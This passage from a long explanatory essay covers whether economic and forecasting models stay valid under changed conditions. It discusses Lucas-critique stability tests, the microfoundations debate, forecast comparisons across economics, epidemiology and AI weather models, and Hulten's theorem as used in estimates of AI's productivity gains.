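| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking | less than 0.000001 | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.64 |

A small p-value means that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the parameters had stayed the same. The models with microfoundations failed this test, and the model without them passed.

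The result is less decisive than the table suggests. The simple forward-looking model failed entirely because its constant terms shifted, and it fitted so badly that a change in its other parameters would have been hard to detect. The version with persistent shocks did better once the test allowed for the small sample (p = 0.11). When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date instead of assuming one in 1979, they found one in the backward-looking model too, in 1983 (p ≈ 0.02). They concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy, and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to evaluate policy.

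One explanation for the backward-looking model's apparent stability, argued by Rudebusch (2002) in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, is that the changes in policy were too small to matter much. In plausible forward-looking economies, the reduced form isn't very sensitive to policy, so shifts of the size seen in the past would leave it looking stable. If he is right, economists can use the reduced form for policies similar to those already tried, but its record is weak evidence that it would hold under a much larger change.

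Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the tests instead. The usual test compares a change in an equation's coefficients with the typical size of its random errors, and assumes that the errors are equally variable before and after the change. But a change in policy can also change how variable the errors are. Lubik and Surico simulated a forward-looking economy 20,000 times, changed only the central bank's rule partway through, and fitted a backward-looking model to the results. The usual test detected the break in the inflation and output equations at most 10% of the time. A test that allowed for the change in variability detected it about five times as often.

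Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test found no break in the inflation or output equation, but the corrected test found a break in each in the early 1980s. The correction made less difference in simulations with a milder policy change, so it wouldn't necessarily overturn every earlier finding of stability. The results restore the case against relying on backward-looking equations after a large policy change. But because Lubik and Surico tested only those equations, the results don't show that the available models with microfoundations were any more stable.

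### The dispute after the financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis revived the argument, because economists had built the standard New Keynesian models to explain ordinary recessions, and the models were of little use for analyzing a financial collapse. Much of the debate took place on economists' blogs.

Paul Krugman denied that models with microfoundations deserve special status. He pointed out that researchers in the physical sciences often use relations between aggregates successfully long before anyone derives them from underlying laws. He called the optimising consumer a metaphor that may or may not be useful, rather than a law of physics, with no better claim to truth than the aggregate relations in older Keynesian models.

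Simon Wren-Lewis thought microfoundations should remain a major way of doing macroeconomics, but not the only one. He explained that they help make a model internally consistent. If consumption responds to events more slowly than a model predicts, a modeller who requires microfoundations can't simply add past consumption to the equation. They have to find a reason for the delay, put it into the households' decision problem and work out what else changes, such as how much people work. Sometimes the new assumption fixes consumption but produces implausible behaviour elsewhere, and the modeller has to start again. This catches errors that someone adjusting one equation at a time would miss.

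Finding microfoundations also takes a long time. Economists needed decades to find them for sticky prices, and governments could not wait. Bruegel quotes Wren-Lewis's distinction between a relation that "currently has no clear microfoundations" and one that can never have them. He thought economists should be free to use the first kind in the meantime if the evidence for it is strong and its implications matter.

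One of his examples concerns households that can't borrow. Suppose these households receive a third of all income and spend every extra pound, while everyone else spends 5% of a windfall straight away and saves the rest. The government pays a one-off tax rebate of 90, shared in proportion to income. Spending rises by 30 + 3 = 33. A model in which all households can borrow predicts a rise of 4.5. A modeller who notices that spending follows current income can get the answer right by adding a term for it, without deriving that term.

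Suppose that banks begin lending to most of the households that couldn't borrow, so that those who still can't borrow receive only a ninth of all income. The same rebate then raises spending by 10 + 4 = 14. The fitted term still gives 33, which is 19 too high, while the model with microfoundations is 9.5 too low. Wren-Lewis argued that both models are wrong and nobody knows beforehand which error will matter more.

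He also argued that an aggregate relation may be more trustworthy if several different microfoundations lead to it. Noah Smith objected that only some of those microfoundations can be at work, and said surveys and experiments could reveal which. Whether it is worth finding out depends on the question, as it did with the two populations of buyers behind the demand curve q = 100 − p.

Smith strongly favoured microfoundations. He thought that data on whole economies contain too little information to choose between models, and that evidence about individuals was the best hope of improving them. But he objected that many existing microfoundations are false, and that a model built on a false account of individuals has no advantage over one that starts from aggregates. He also doubted that preferences are as fixed as the models assume, since a change in policy might alter people's willingness to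 take risks.

Tony Yates defended the standard view that the Lucas critique is important and that the inflation of the 1970s confirmed it. He accepted New Keynesian models but was suspicious of Calvo pricing. Smith asked why economists singled out that assumption when rival models contained others just as odd, such as people who trade only with strangers they will never meet again.

Stephen Williamson gave a different defence, which avoids some of these objections. He conceded that standard theory predicts individual behaviour poorly. In his view, microfoundations are a set of components, including goals, constraints and information, that explain the behaviour of fairly large groups. Economists can swap these components to see which produce a result. Evidence from outside the model still matters. Williamson would hesitate to trust a model that works only when people respond weakly to some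 incentive if other studies find that they respond ten times as strongly. This is a reasonable defence of how economists build models, but it makes the choice of microfoundations depend on their usefulness, which means giving up the claim that they are valid under any policy.

### Blanchard's classes of model

In 2017 and 2018 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, proposed that economists use five classes of model for different purposes, rather than one kind for everything. Foundational models are for making deep theoretical points and needn't match the data closely. DSGE models are for exploring how particular imperfections, such as sticky prices, affect the whole economy, and strict microfoundations are useful for this. Policy models are for estimating the effects of actual policies, so they must fit the data, but their theory can be looser. Toy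 models, such as the pair of curves in introductory textbooks that determines output and the interest rate, give a quick first answer. Forecasting models should forecast as well as possible, with or without help from theory.

Experience at central banks supports the separation. Kevin Grier, another economist in Bruegel's round-up, observed that the banks had spent heavily on making DSGE models forecast well and had largely abandoned microfoundations in the process. Modellers chose whichever assumption about behaviour gave the best forecast, regardless of the evidence for it, or added unexplained shocks until the model fitted. A model adjusted this way may forecast well, but its microfoundations are no longer a reason to trust it under a new policy.

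Policy models still need invariance under Blanchard's scheme. A looser equation for consumption is acceptable if it will hold under the policy in question, which modelers still have to check. For forecasting models, the choice between kinds depends only on which has the better record.

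## Do models of mechanisms forecast better than models fitted to past data?

Models of mechanisms don't consistently forecast better than models fitted to past data. Economists, epidemiologists and meteorologists have used both kinds to forecast the same events, and which kind is more accurate depends on the field, the period and the measure of error. The evidence only partly supports the common expectation that fitted models do well while conditions resemble the past and fail once they don't.

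### Vector autoregressions and DSGE models

Christopher Sims proposed the main fitted rival to structural models of the economy in 1980. He thought the large models of the time rested on restrictions that nobody had good reason to believe, such as leaving a variable out of an equation because the theory had no place for it. His alternative, the vector autoregression (VAR), predicts each variable from the recent values of every variable in the model. With only inflation and growth, and a memory of one quarter, a VAR might look like this:

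next inflation = 0.5 + 0.7(inflation) + 0.1(growth)

next growth = 2 − 0.2(inflation) + 0.3(growth)

If inflation is 2% and growth is 3%, the equations forecast 2.2% inflation and 2.5% growth for the next quarter. Putting those forecasts back in gives 2.29% and 2.31% for the quarter after that. The equations don't explain why growth raises inflation.

The number of coefficients in a VAR increases quickly with the size of the model. A VAR that uses the past four quarters of seven variables has 29 coefficients in each equation and 203 altogether, while thirty years of quarterly data provide only 120 observations of each variable. A model fitted to so little data without constraints will fit noise in the sample and forecast badly. Forecasters therefore often use a Bayesian VAR, which starts from plausible values for the coefficients and adjusts them to the data.

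A DSGE model, which grew out of Lucas's programme, also turns the present state of the economy into a forecast, but its theory of households and firms restricts how the coefficients relate to one another. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the standard example in 2007. It uses seven data series and has 36 estimated parameters, 17 of which describe random shocks. They found that it forecast well compared with VARs, which persuaded central banks to take such models seriously for forecasting.

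Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested the same model under more realistic conditions. For meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated the DSGE model and a Bayesian VAR using only the data available at the time. They compared forecasts up to eight quarters ahead with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared for the same meeting using judgement. They measured error by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which weights large misses heavily.

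By this measure the DSGE model forecast better in almost every comparison, the only exception being the Greenbook's inflation forecasts at the shortest horizons, which were better. But all the forecasts were poor. The table gives the share of the variation in actual inflation and growth that each set of forecasts accounted for (the adjusted R²).

| Forecast | Inflation, current quarter | Inflation, next quarter | Growth, current quarter | Growth, next quarter |
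|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Bayesian VAR | 17% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Greenbook | 48% | 8% | 13% | 1% |

A constant forecast equal to the whole period's average would have done about as well as any of them, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Six quarters ahead, the DSGE model's typical error for inflation was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. A 95% range around its forecast was therefore 3.6 points wide, which Edge and Gürkaynak considered of little use to policymakers.

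This doesn't prove the model was wrong. Inflation stayed close to constant in those years, so there was little to predict. If a central bank reacts strongly to every foreseeable rise in inflation, it removes the foreseeable part and leaves only surprises. The DSGE model implies that inflation should be hard to forecast under such a policy. A correct model and a wrong one would then have equally bad records, and we couldn't use either record to judge how well either model predicts the effect of a new policy.

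The calm ended with the recession that began in late 2007. Edge and Gürkaynak extended the comparison to early 2010. The Federal Reserve keeps the Greenbook confidential for five years, so they replaced it with the average forecast of about fifty banks, companies and consultants. These judgement-based forecasts adjusted to the recession faster than either model. The DSGE model had no banks, so it could represent a collapse in lending only as an unexplained shock.

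### Curves and transmission in the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began to forecast American deaths from COVID-19 with a fitted curve. IHME assumed that cumulative deaths in each state would follow an S-shape, so that daily deaths would rise and fall symmetrically. Most states had not yet reached a peak, so IHME based the timing largely on places that had. At first, the only such place was Wuhan, China.

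A transmission model starts from how the disease spreads. In the simplest version,

new infections per day = β × infected × susceptible / population,

where β combines how often people meet with how easily they infect each other. The equation doesn't fix the shape of the epidemic in advance, because β can change when people change their behaviour.

Suppose daily deaths climb from 500 to a peak of 2,000 in twenty days. A symmetrical curve fitted to the rise predicts 500 again twenty days after the peak. In a transmission model, the decline depends on how many others each infected person infects. If restrictions lower that number to 0.9 and each round of infection takes five days, deaths fall by a tenth every five days, ignoring the delay between infection and death. After twenty days there are still about 1,300 a day. If the restrictions then end and the number rises to 1.2, deaths double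 over the next twenty days, a second wave that the fitted curve can't represent.

IHME's actual error was in the same direction. In April 2020 its central forecast was about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but the reported total passed 60,000 before the end of April. IHME added a transmission model to its method in May.

Transmission models had a different weakness, because the transmission equation contains no theory of how people will respond to rising deaths or to government restrictions. Researchers at Imperial College London calculated in March 2020 that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the actual number of deaths can't confirm or refute the calculation. To forecast actual deaths, a modeller also has to predict how people will respond. Lucas raised the same problem about expectations, and here it affects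 a model whose mechanism is biological.

The largest test of both approaches was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up in April 2020. Teams could use any method. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Every week it combined the latest forecasts into a single ensemble forecast.

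In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The score penalised forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes that fell outside those ranges. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, was the most consistently accurate. About two thirds of the 27 individual models did better than a naive baseline in which the coming weeks resembled the last one. Errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

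The Hub's record doesn't establish an advantage for either kind of model. The accuracy of individual models varied greatly between states, periods and horizons, and many teams mixed the two approaches, for example by re-estimating the rate of transmission from recent deaths each week. The record does support combining the two kinds, because models built on different assumptions tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 of the models across 49 states and found that the accuracy of a model's central forecast was a poor guide to how far to trust its stated range.

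### Ordinary weather

Weather provides a much larger test, because forecasters can check their predictions for thousands of places twice a day. The leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), divides the atmosphere into a grid, estimates its current state from observations, and repeatedly applies equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. ECMWF runs one forecast at high resolution, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 others with slightly different starting conditions to show the range of possible outcomes.

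AI weather models replace the equations with a neural network. Developers train the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead. As with a VAR, the forecaster feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. The networks still depend partly on physics, because ERA5 combines observations with a physical model, and most AI forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's state produced by a physics-based system.

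AI models are now ahead of physics-based models on ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather over land in 2020. GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller errors than HRES for temperature at most horizons, and all three AI models had smaller errors for wind speed at nearly all horizons.

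The newest AI systems also produce ensembles. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, GenCast and FGN, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared the whole range of predicted outcomes with the actual one, using a measure that equals the average absolute error when a forecast is a single number. For forecasts three days ahead, GenCast's errors were 17% smaller than the ECMWF ensemble's, and FGN's were 25% smaller.

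### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether this advantage holds when the weather is more extreme than anything in the training data. They defined a heat record as a temperature above every value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, and defined cold and wind records similarly. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, but a single heatwave can produce many of them because each grid cell and time counts separately.

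On these records the order reversed, and HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost all horizons. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to poor extrapolation, because the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while the laws of physics also hold for unprecedented weather.

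This comparison includes only cases in which a record occurred, so it favors models that predict records too often, because their false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and made further checks. In one, they compared how many false alarms each model would give when catching the same share of records. In another, they kept only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in both checks.

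*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared HRES with three AI models on records from 2022 and found that the ranking depended on how error was measured. The table converts its heat results, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, into numbers per 100 actual records.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
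|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES correctly predicted the most records but also gave by far the most false alarms. It generally ranked first when Biegert and colleagues measured errors only where a record occurred, but last at the longer horizons when they used a measure that also penalised false alarms.

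Both measures penalise missed records and false alarms unequally. If the old record is 40°C, a forecast of 39 when the temperature reaches 41 adds 4 to the total squared error under the first measure and 1 under the second. A forecast of 41 when the temperature reaches only 39 adds nothing under the first and 3 under the second. A hospital that needs warning of dangerous heat would care more about the missed record, and might reasonably prefer HRES.

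Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information the forecasts contained and how closely their values matched what happened, and found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about record-breaking events. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used what had followed similar forecasts in the past to correct each model's forecasts, then scored them. After correction, AI models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking barely changed at record-breaking levels.

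How these AI models are trained explains part of the difference. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the average is 37.8°C, so the forecast stays below a record of 40°C even if the network has learned the 30% chance correctly. HRES calculates one possible future, which will sometimes be the 42°C one.

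Ensembles avoid this problem because they can show the 30% chance directly. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared GenCast and FGN with the ECMWF ensemble on heat records in 2022, and the AI models forecast these records better. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not). Three days ahead, GenCast's score was 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's and FGN's was 24% better.

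Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on the horizon, were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble. The figure was 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. The AI ensembles were slightly larger, with 56 and 64 members, but far too slightly to explain the gap. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 ECMWF forecasts made twelve hours earlier, while the AI ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the one recorded.

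A little fitting also improved the physics-based forecasts. Wessel and colleagues corrected the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical model based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast fell to 9–16%, about as low as for the AI models, although the Brier score improved by only 14%.

These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained about 796,000 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some horizons. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, by 7–19%. The study covers only temperature in a single year, but it is good evidence that AI models don't always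 lose their advantage when a local record is broken.

### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones are a harder test than heat because the strongest winds are rare and cover a small area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 storms of at least hurricane strength, 53 of them from 2025. For the 41 storms in 2025 with enough data to compare, FGN predicted storm position better than the ECMWF ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did so 78% of the time.

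Both AI models underestimated the storms' highest winds, while the ECMWF ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. Yet the AI models nearly reproduced the relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

This weakness may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the intensities that FGN and GenCast predicted stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. Chalumeau and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. The storms they studied also weren't necessarily stronger than those in the training data.

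### Does one pattern fit all three fields?

The economic forecasts don't fit the expected pattern. The DSGE model had smaller errors than the Bayesian VAR in the calm years, when a fitted model should have done best. A likely reason is that theory left it with far fewer parameters to estimate, which helps when data are scarce even if the theory is partly false. When conditions changed, the DSGE model was less accurate than forecasters who read the news, despite its microfoundations.

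IHME's curve does fit the pattern, since it failed when the epidemic declined differently from the examples it was based on. But it was a particularly rigid fitted model. Other statistical models in the Forecast Hub could update their forecasts every week as new deaths were reported, and their record doesn't show the same failure.

For weather, the answer depends on what counts as outside the range of past conditions. The heat in London in July 2022 was unprecedented there but not in the world, and a network trained on global data can learn from hot days elsewhere. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because the weather pattern resembled past extremes in other regions.

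Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then used both to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The second version could not forecast them accurately. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores did not show which one would fail on the strongest storms.

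## When can a partial model be right without the details?

A partial model can be right when the details it omits would not change the relation it keeps. Economists know several cases where this holds, and for some they can estimate how large a change would make the model wrong.

### Marschak's Maxim and sufficient statistics

Under Marschak's Maxim, an economist looks for the smallest set of quantities that answers the question. For a tax's effect on the price in the two-equation market, the fraction d/(b + d) is enough. Suppose the government now asks how much the tax costs buyers and sellers beyond the revenue it raises.

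A tax of 10 cuts sales from 40 units to 35. Each of the five lost units was worth more to some buyer than it cost to make. The gap rises from nothing at 40 units to 10 at 35 units, so it averages 5 and the loss is 25. In general,

loss = ½ × k × (tax)²,

where k is the fall in sales for each unit of tax, here 0.5. The slopes of the two curves matter only through k, which equals bd/(b + d). If b is 0.75 and d is 1.5, k is still 0.5 and the loss is still 25, even though the price now rises by 6.67 instead of 5. An economist who has measured k from past tax changes doesn't need to know either slope.

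Raj Chetty called quantities like k "sufficient statistics" in a 2009 article and presented them as a bridge between structural and reduced-form methods. The tax formula comes from Arnold Harberger's work in the 1960s. It applies to people with very different tastes, because anyone who has already made the best choice available loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. The economist can therefore ignore most of the ways buyers rearrange their spending after the tax.

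One of the formula's two conditions is that k must be the same at the new tax as at the taxes used to measure it. A k measured at taxes of 5 and 10 may be wrong for a tax of 40, because buyers might give up the product altogether at that level.

The other condition is that the rest of the economy has no taxes or similar distortions that interact with this one. Suppose buyers replace the five lost units with five units of another good, which already carries a tax of 4. The government collects an extra 20 there, so the net loss is 5 instead of 25. A general formula would include a term for every such response, and nobody could estimate them all. Kleven argues that the versions economists can estimate are therefore structural approaches, despite their reputation for avoiding structural assumptions. He is right that the short formula depends on assumptions about the economy, but checking whether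 the obvious substitutes are taxed is much easier than estimating everyone's preferences.

### Markets with random traders

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a demand curve can slope downwards even if consumers have no preferences. Suppose each consumer has an income of 100 and divides it at random between bread and other things. When a loaf costs 1, each buys between 0 and 100 loaves, and the average is 50. When a loaf costs 2, the most anyone can afford is 50, and the average falls to 25. Total demand is the same as if every consumer had chosen to spend half their income on bread.

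The budget produces this result without a theory of consumer psychology. The result does require many consumers, since a single random shopper might easily buy more bread after the price went up. The same demand curve would correctly predict sales after a bread tax, but the welfare loss calculated from it with Harberger's formula would be meaningless. The formula infers what a loaf is worth to people from what they choose to pay for it, and random choices don't contain that information.

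Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested a similar idea in 1993 with computer programs that traded in an auction. Each buyer had a private value for the good, each seller had a cost, and all of them called out random prices until a bid and an offer crossed. When a rule prevented the programs from trading at a loss, they achieved about 97% or more of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as human traders in the same markets. Without the rule, they did much worse, achieving less than half of the possible gains in one market.

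The rule works because it limits each trader's range of prices. A buyer who values the good at 150 can bid up to 150, and so is more likely to trade than a buyer who values it at 60. The trades that create the most value therefore tend to happen even though nobody is looking for them.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found a limit to this result in 1997. When the supply and demand curves were not roughly symmetrical, the random traders' average price could stay far from the price at which supply equals demand. The constraint was enough to explain why the right people traded, but predicting the price sometimes required modeling how traders learn. Gode and Sunder's traders also couldn't buy in order to resell, so we can't learn from the experiment whether psychology matters in a speculative bubble.

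### Hulten's theorem

Under Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem, a productivity gain in one industry raises GDP, to a first approximation, by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If electricity companies sell 50 billion a year in an economy with a GDP of 1,000 billion, their share is 5%, and a 10% gain in their productivity raises GDP by 0.5%. Sales include what an industry sells to other firms, so the shares of all industries add up to more than 100%.

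The companies can now produce the same electricity with labour, fuel and equipment worth nearly 5 billion less. In a competitive economy, inputs earn about the same wherever firms use them, so the freed inputs produce other goods and services worth nearly 5 billion. The economist doesn't need to know which industries use the electricity or where the workers go. The same reasoning simplifies the tax formula, because small rearrangements matter little when resources are already in their best use.

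ParrotRobot, an engineer who posts on a forum about AI, summarizes the theorem by saying that if a sector is 11% of GDP, the economy is "11% bottlenecked" on it. This summary is good for small changes but misleading for large ones.

Whether Hulten's theorem holds also depends on the time horizon. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) describes it as a long-run result, which applies once the economy has fully adjusted. In the paper's example, a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output eventually falls by 2%. Before firms have adjusted, the loss can be larger. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms can't quickly change their supply chains, so a shortage in one sector spreads to its customers. In this model, the theorem fails in the short run but holds again in the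 long run, after prices have adjusted and profits have returned to zero. The paper cites disruptions during the COVID-19 pandemic in which losses far exceeded the affected sector's share of GDP, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

### Large changes

Even with full adjustment, the theorem can fail badly if the change is large and the input is hard to replace. Let e be the supply of electricity relative to today's, and suppose that total output, also relative to today's, is

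output = 1 / (0.05/e + 0.95).

Electricity's share starts at 5%. Firms can't easily replace electricity, so a 10% rise in its relative price reduces their relative use of it by only about 5%.

| Supply of electricity | Hulten's prediction for output | Actual change in output | Electricity's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | +0.5% | +0.46% | 4.6% |
| Falls by 10% | −0.5% | −0.55% | 5.5% |
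| Rises fivefold | +20% | +4.2% | 1.0% |
| Falls by 80% | −4% | −16.7% | 20.8% |

The prediction is nearly exact for changes of 10%. It is almost five times too high for the fivefold increase, because firms soon have more electricity than they can use well. It is about four times too low for the 80% cut.

The last column shows why. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes and shows that the error depends on how the industry's share moves. Electricity becomes so expensive after the 80% cut that its share quadruples, and each further unit lost does more harm. The average of the shares before and after the cut is about 13%. Multiplying the cut by this average, with the changes in electricity and output both measured in logarithms, predicts a 19% fall in output, much closer to the truth than 4%.

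Two industries of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much they matter to the economy. In the United States, the electricity industry and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP. If Walmart became much less productive, customers would go to other shops and its share would shrink, but if power stations became much less productive, electricity's share would soar. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that allowing for such changes in share almost triples the estimated damage to output from the 1970s oil shocks.

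The correction requires only some of the detail that Hulten's theorem leaves out. In the electricity example, the only extra number needed is how easily firms can replace electricity. For a real economy, Baqaee and Farhi also had to account for the links between industries and how easily workers and capital can move.

### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given quantity of inputs. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks instead of industries. As long as AI only lowers the cost of particular tasks, the gain in TFP is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving.

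He took the inputs from other people's research:

- AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, according to a 2023 study of exposure to language models.
- Firms could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- The average saving in labour costs is 27%, the midpoint between a 40% saving in an experiment on writing and a 14% gain in a study of customer support.
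- Labour makes up slightly more than half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that by the cost saving gives 0.046 × 0.144, a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. An earlier draft gave 0.71%, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reported.

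Acemoglu considered even this too high because the early experiments studied tasks that are easy to learn. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for an AI system to learn from. He lowered his estimate to about 0.53% to account for these harder tasks.

### Objections and later estimates

Most of the disagreement about Acemoglu's result is about the numbers he multiplied. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the same calculation would give 2.9% instead of 0.66%. If, in addition, half of all tasks were exposed and the saving on each were 30%, it would give 15%, or about 1.4% a year. The experiments behind the 27% used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so anyone who expects AI to improve greatly within the decade has a reason to use higher numbers, and can do so without rejecting Hulten's theorem.

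In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but drew on a wider range of studies for the inputs. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times his estimate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used Hulten's theorem in 2025, with time savings that Claude had estimated from conversations with users. It estimated that existing models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them within a decade. Anthropic later reduced this to roughly 1 point after allowing for tasks on which Claude fails. Labour productivity usually rises faster than TFP, so Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with Acemoglu's. They also need independent confirmation, because the company was estimating the value of its own product.

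The method can't account for new tasks, because it multiplies each saving by the task's present share of the economy, and a task that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a forum post, bases its criticism on the four channels through which Acemoglu thought AI could affect productivity. His estimate covers only two of them, automating more tasks and improving the work that people still do. Acemoglu argued in the paper that companies were directing AI mainly towards automation. He also expected some new tasks to be harmful, such as producing manipulative content, which can add to GDP while making people worse off. He left out revolutionary effects on science because he thought them unlikely within ten years. These judgements about what firms will do and when are reasonable, but they don't follow from Hulten's theorem.

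Accounting for large changes can lower or raise the estimate. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. Such bottlenecks make a large saving on a few tasks worth less than the theorem predicts, as with the fivefold increase in electricity.

If AI automates most tasks, the error has the opposite sign. Suppose tasks combine as electricity and other inputs do in the formula above, and AI makes 90% of them almost free. Multiplying 90% of tasks by a saving of nearly 100% gives a gain of about 90%, but output becomes 1/0.1, or ten times what it was, even if nobody moves from the automated tasks to the others. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes this argument with a more general formula, in which a parameter ρ measures how badly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The electricity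 formula is the case where ρ = −1. According to the paper, bottlenecks would prevent a massive increase in output only if ρ were below about −2, which may be outside the range economists consider plausible.

A fuller model of the economy does not settle the matter. *GATE* explicitly represents bottlenecks between human and automated work, but it uses a single ρ that never changes. Its developers acknowledge that the real pattern is likely to be much richer and to change over time, and that the model leaves out some bottlenecks other economists have proposed.

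Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the AI systems of 2023 would raise productivity if firms adopted them gradually. It is a poor guide to the effect of much more capable systems, because they would differ mainly in the share of tasks they affect.

### Should we judge a model only by its predictions?

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of models with false assumptions in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples was an expert billiards player. We can predict his shots well by assuming that he calculates the angles and forces, although he does not.

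Friedman was right that realism has no value for its own sake. Becker's random shoppers are absurd as a description of people, but his model correctly predicts that sales fall when the price rises. Many realistic details, such as the colour of the billiard balls, would not improve a prediction.

His test works less well when we have to choose a model before the conditions change. The false supply curve in the two-equation market would have passed the test until demand changed. The billiards example might have the same problem if the balls were heavier. Someone who calculated each shot would account for the new weight and play as well as before, but the actual player would need practice.

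In 1992, the philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's position to buying a used car after only a road test. The buyer could ignore the engine only if the test covered every road and every kind of weather the car would ever meet. No test can do that, so a sensible buyer also looks under the bonnet for parts that are likely to fail.

Todd and Wolpin (2023) explain that evaluating a programme nobody has tried depends on structural invariance. Their 2006 study examined a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. They built a model of families' decisions using data from households that had not received the payments, predicted the programme's effect, and compared the prediction with the result of a randomised experiment. The model came reasonably close, which gave them some reason to trust its predictions for payments of other sizes.

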